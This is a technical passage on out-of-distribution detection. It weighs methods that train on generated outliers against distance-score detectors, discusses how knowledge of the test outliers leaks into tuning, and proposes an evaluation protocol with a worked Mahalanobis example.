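In WOOD's clothing experiments, training on thousands of additional bags did not make up for a lack of ankle boots. With 4,096 bags as training outliers, WOOD caught 66.2% of the test outliers. Half of the test outliers were bags, so if it caught every bag, it caught only 32% of the boots. With 4,096 examples of both classes, it caught 99.5% of the test outliers.

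SEE-OoD apparently overcame this with 16 bags, though with only four it did worse than fine-tuning on the real outliers alone. At a stricter threshold, which accepts 99% of known images, SEE-OoD caught every outlier after training on 512 bags and no boots, while WOOD caught 98.9% after training on 4,096 of each. SEE-OoD's near-perfect scores need independent confirmation, because it would be surprising if generated outliers were more informative than thousands of real ones. Song and colleagues also used different batch sizes and training lengths for the two methods, so the generator isn't the only difference between them.

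### How knowledge of the test outliers gets into training

Coverage can look better than it is because the experimenter knows which outliers the test contains and can, for example, tune the detector on them. Lee and colleagues chose among 126 combinations of settings using examples from each test outlier dataset. Suppose the combinations are equally good on average over all kinds of outlier, but their AUROCs on any one kind vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 126 will then score about 8 points above average on the kind used for tuning and no better than average on others.

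Tuning can also favour the comparison methods. Song and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of known images and outliers to tune ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. Yoon and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector was also tuned on the validation part of the test outliers, and it was among the most fragile detectors in their search.

The choice of outlier dataset can have the same effect. An experimenter who knows that the test contains photographs of rooms may choose images of scenery for training, without copying any test images. A prompt that names the test category does this more directly, and this may have happened with the maths problems that Abbas and colleagues generated.

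A protocol to prevent this would have these steps:

1. Set aside several collections of test outliers, both near and far, before building the generator. Ideally, people who don't know how it works collect or write them.
2. Choose the settings, prompts, outlier datasets and stopping point using other outliers. If none are available, withhold each known class in turn and tune on those.
3. Give the generator the known classes only, and publish the exact prompts, filters and number of attempts.
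4. Set the threshold from known validation inputs, not from outliers.
5. Give a detector without outliers the same classifier and the same amount of tuning. Include a crude generator, such as random word replacement, for comparison.
6. Run the final test once for each of several random seeds, and report every outlier collection separately.

This doesn't prevent a pretrained model from having seen the test data. Testing on outliers written after the model's training ended would reduce that risk. Comparing the detector's miss rates on held-out generated outliers and on each real collection would then show how much the generated ones understate the miss rate on real outliers.

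### Detectors that train on no outliers

Detectors trained with generated outliers need to outperform detectors that don't use them. Song and colleagues' experiments include several of the second kind. The table again gives the percentage of outliers each detector catches when it accepts 95% of known images.

| Known data | Test outliers | Energy | ODIN | Mahalanobis | VOS | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
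| FashionMNIST, eight classes | The other two | 65.3 | 68.6 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| SVHN, eight digits | The other two | 72.7 | 70.4 | 21.6 | 65.9 | 34.4 |
| MNIST, five digits | 1 and 7 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 86.2 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 77.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 81.0 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 78.1 | 81.5 | 88.1 | 80.8 | No convergence |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector were tuned on outliers, which gave them an advantage. The energy score had no settings to tune, yet it beat both methods of generating outliers on the clothing and house-number splits, where the outliers are near. The generated outliers helped more with the far outliers in the last two rows, but the Mahalanobis detector did better there.

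For text, the strongest simple alternative combines a pretrained encoder with a distance score. The Mahalanobis score is the smallest distance from an input's feature vector h to the average μ_k of any known class:

score = minimum over k of (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes. Suppose the torch class has its mean at (4, 1), with a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. A request at (6, 1) scores 2² / 4 = 1. A request at (4, 2) is closer to the mean in a straight line, but it scores 1² / 0.25 = 4 because torch requests vary little in the second feature.

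With this score, Kim and colleagues' ordinary RoBERTa classifier reached an AUROC on CLINC150 about two points higher than POG's detector, which was built on a much weaker network. A better encoder has therefore helped more on this test than generating outliers has.

Experiments by Uppaal and colleagues and the study of the LLaMA models indicated that the encoder doesn't always need fine-tuning. Distance scores require no assumption about where the outliers will be, but they do badly when the features don't separate outliers from known inputs, as with Kim and colleagues' film reviews edited to reverse the opinion.

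### When generated outliers still add something

Generated outliers are most useful when a good distance score still leaves many errors and the generator can draw on information that the in-distribution data lack. CoNAL met both conditions, since its classifiers had plenty of room for improvement and GPT-3 and GPT-J could generate text about subjects outside the known classes. On CLINC150 with a modern encoder, detection can improve by only two or three points of AUROC, and an autoencoder trained on the same 15,000 requests adds little new information.

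Generated outliers can also help when a large encoder is too slow or expensive to run on every input and a small classifier has to be used instead. The fair comparison is then with a distance score on the same small classifier.

A small sample of real outliers makes generation more promising, because it gives the generator some information about what users send. AEPOG used unlabelled queries this way, and SEE-OoD used labelled images. The developer should still check that the generated outliers improve on training with the real ones alone. They didn't when SEE-OoD had only four real outliers.

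A developer who trains without outliers can still use a generator for testing. Yoon and colleagues' search found failures in detectors that had near-perfect scores. For the phone assistant, a language model could write many versions of a request that the detector correctly rejects, such as "turn on the Bluetooth please", and a person could check the versions the detector accepts. If one of these is actually a request the assistant supports, the reviewer loses a few seconds, whereas training on it as an outlier could teach the assistant to refuse that request.
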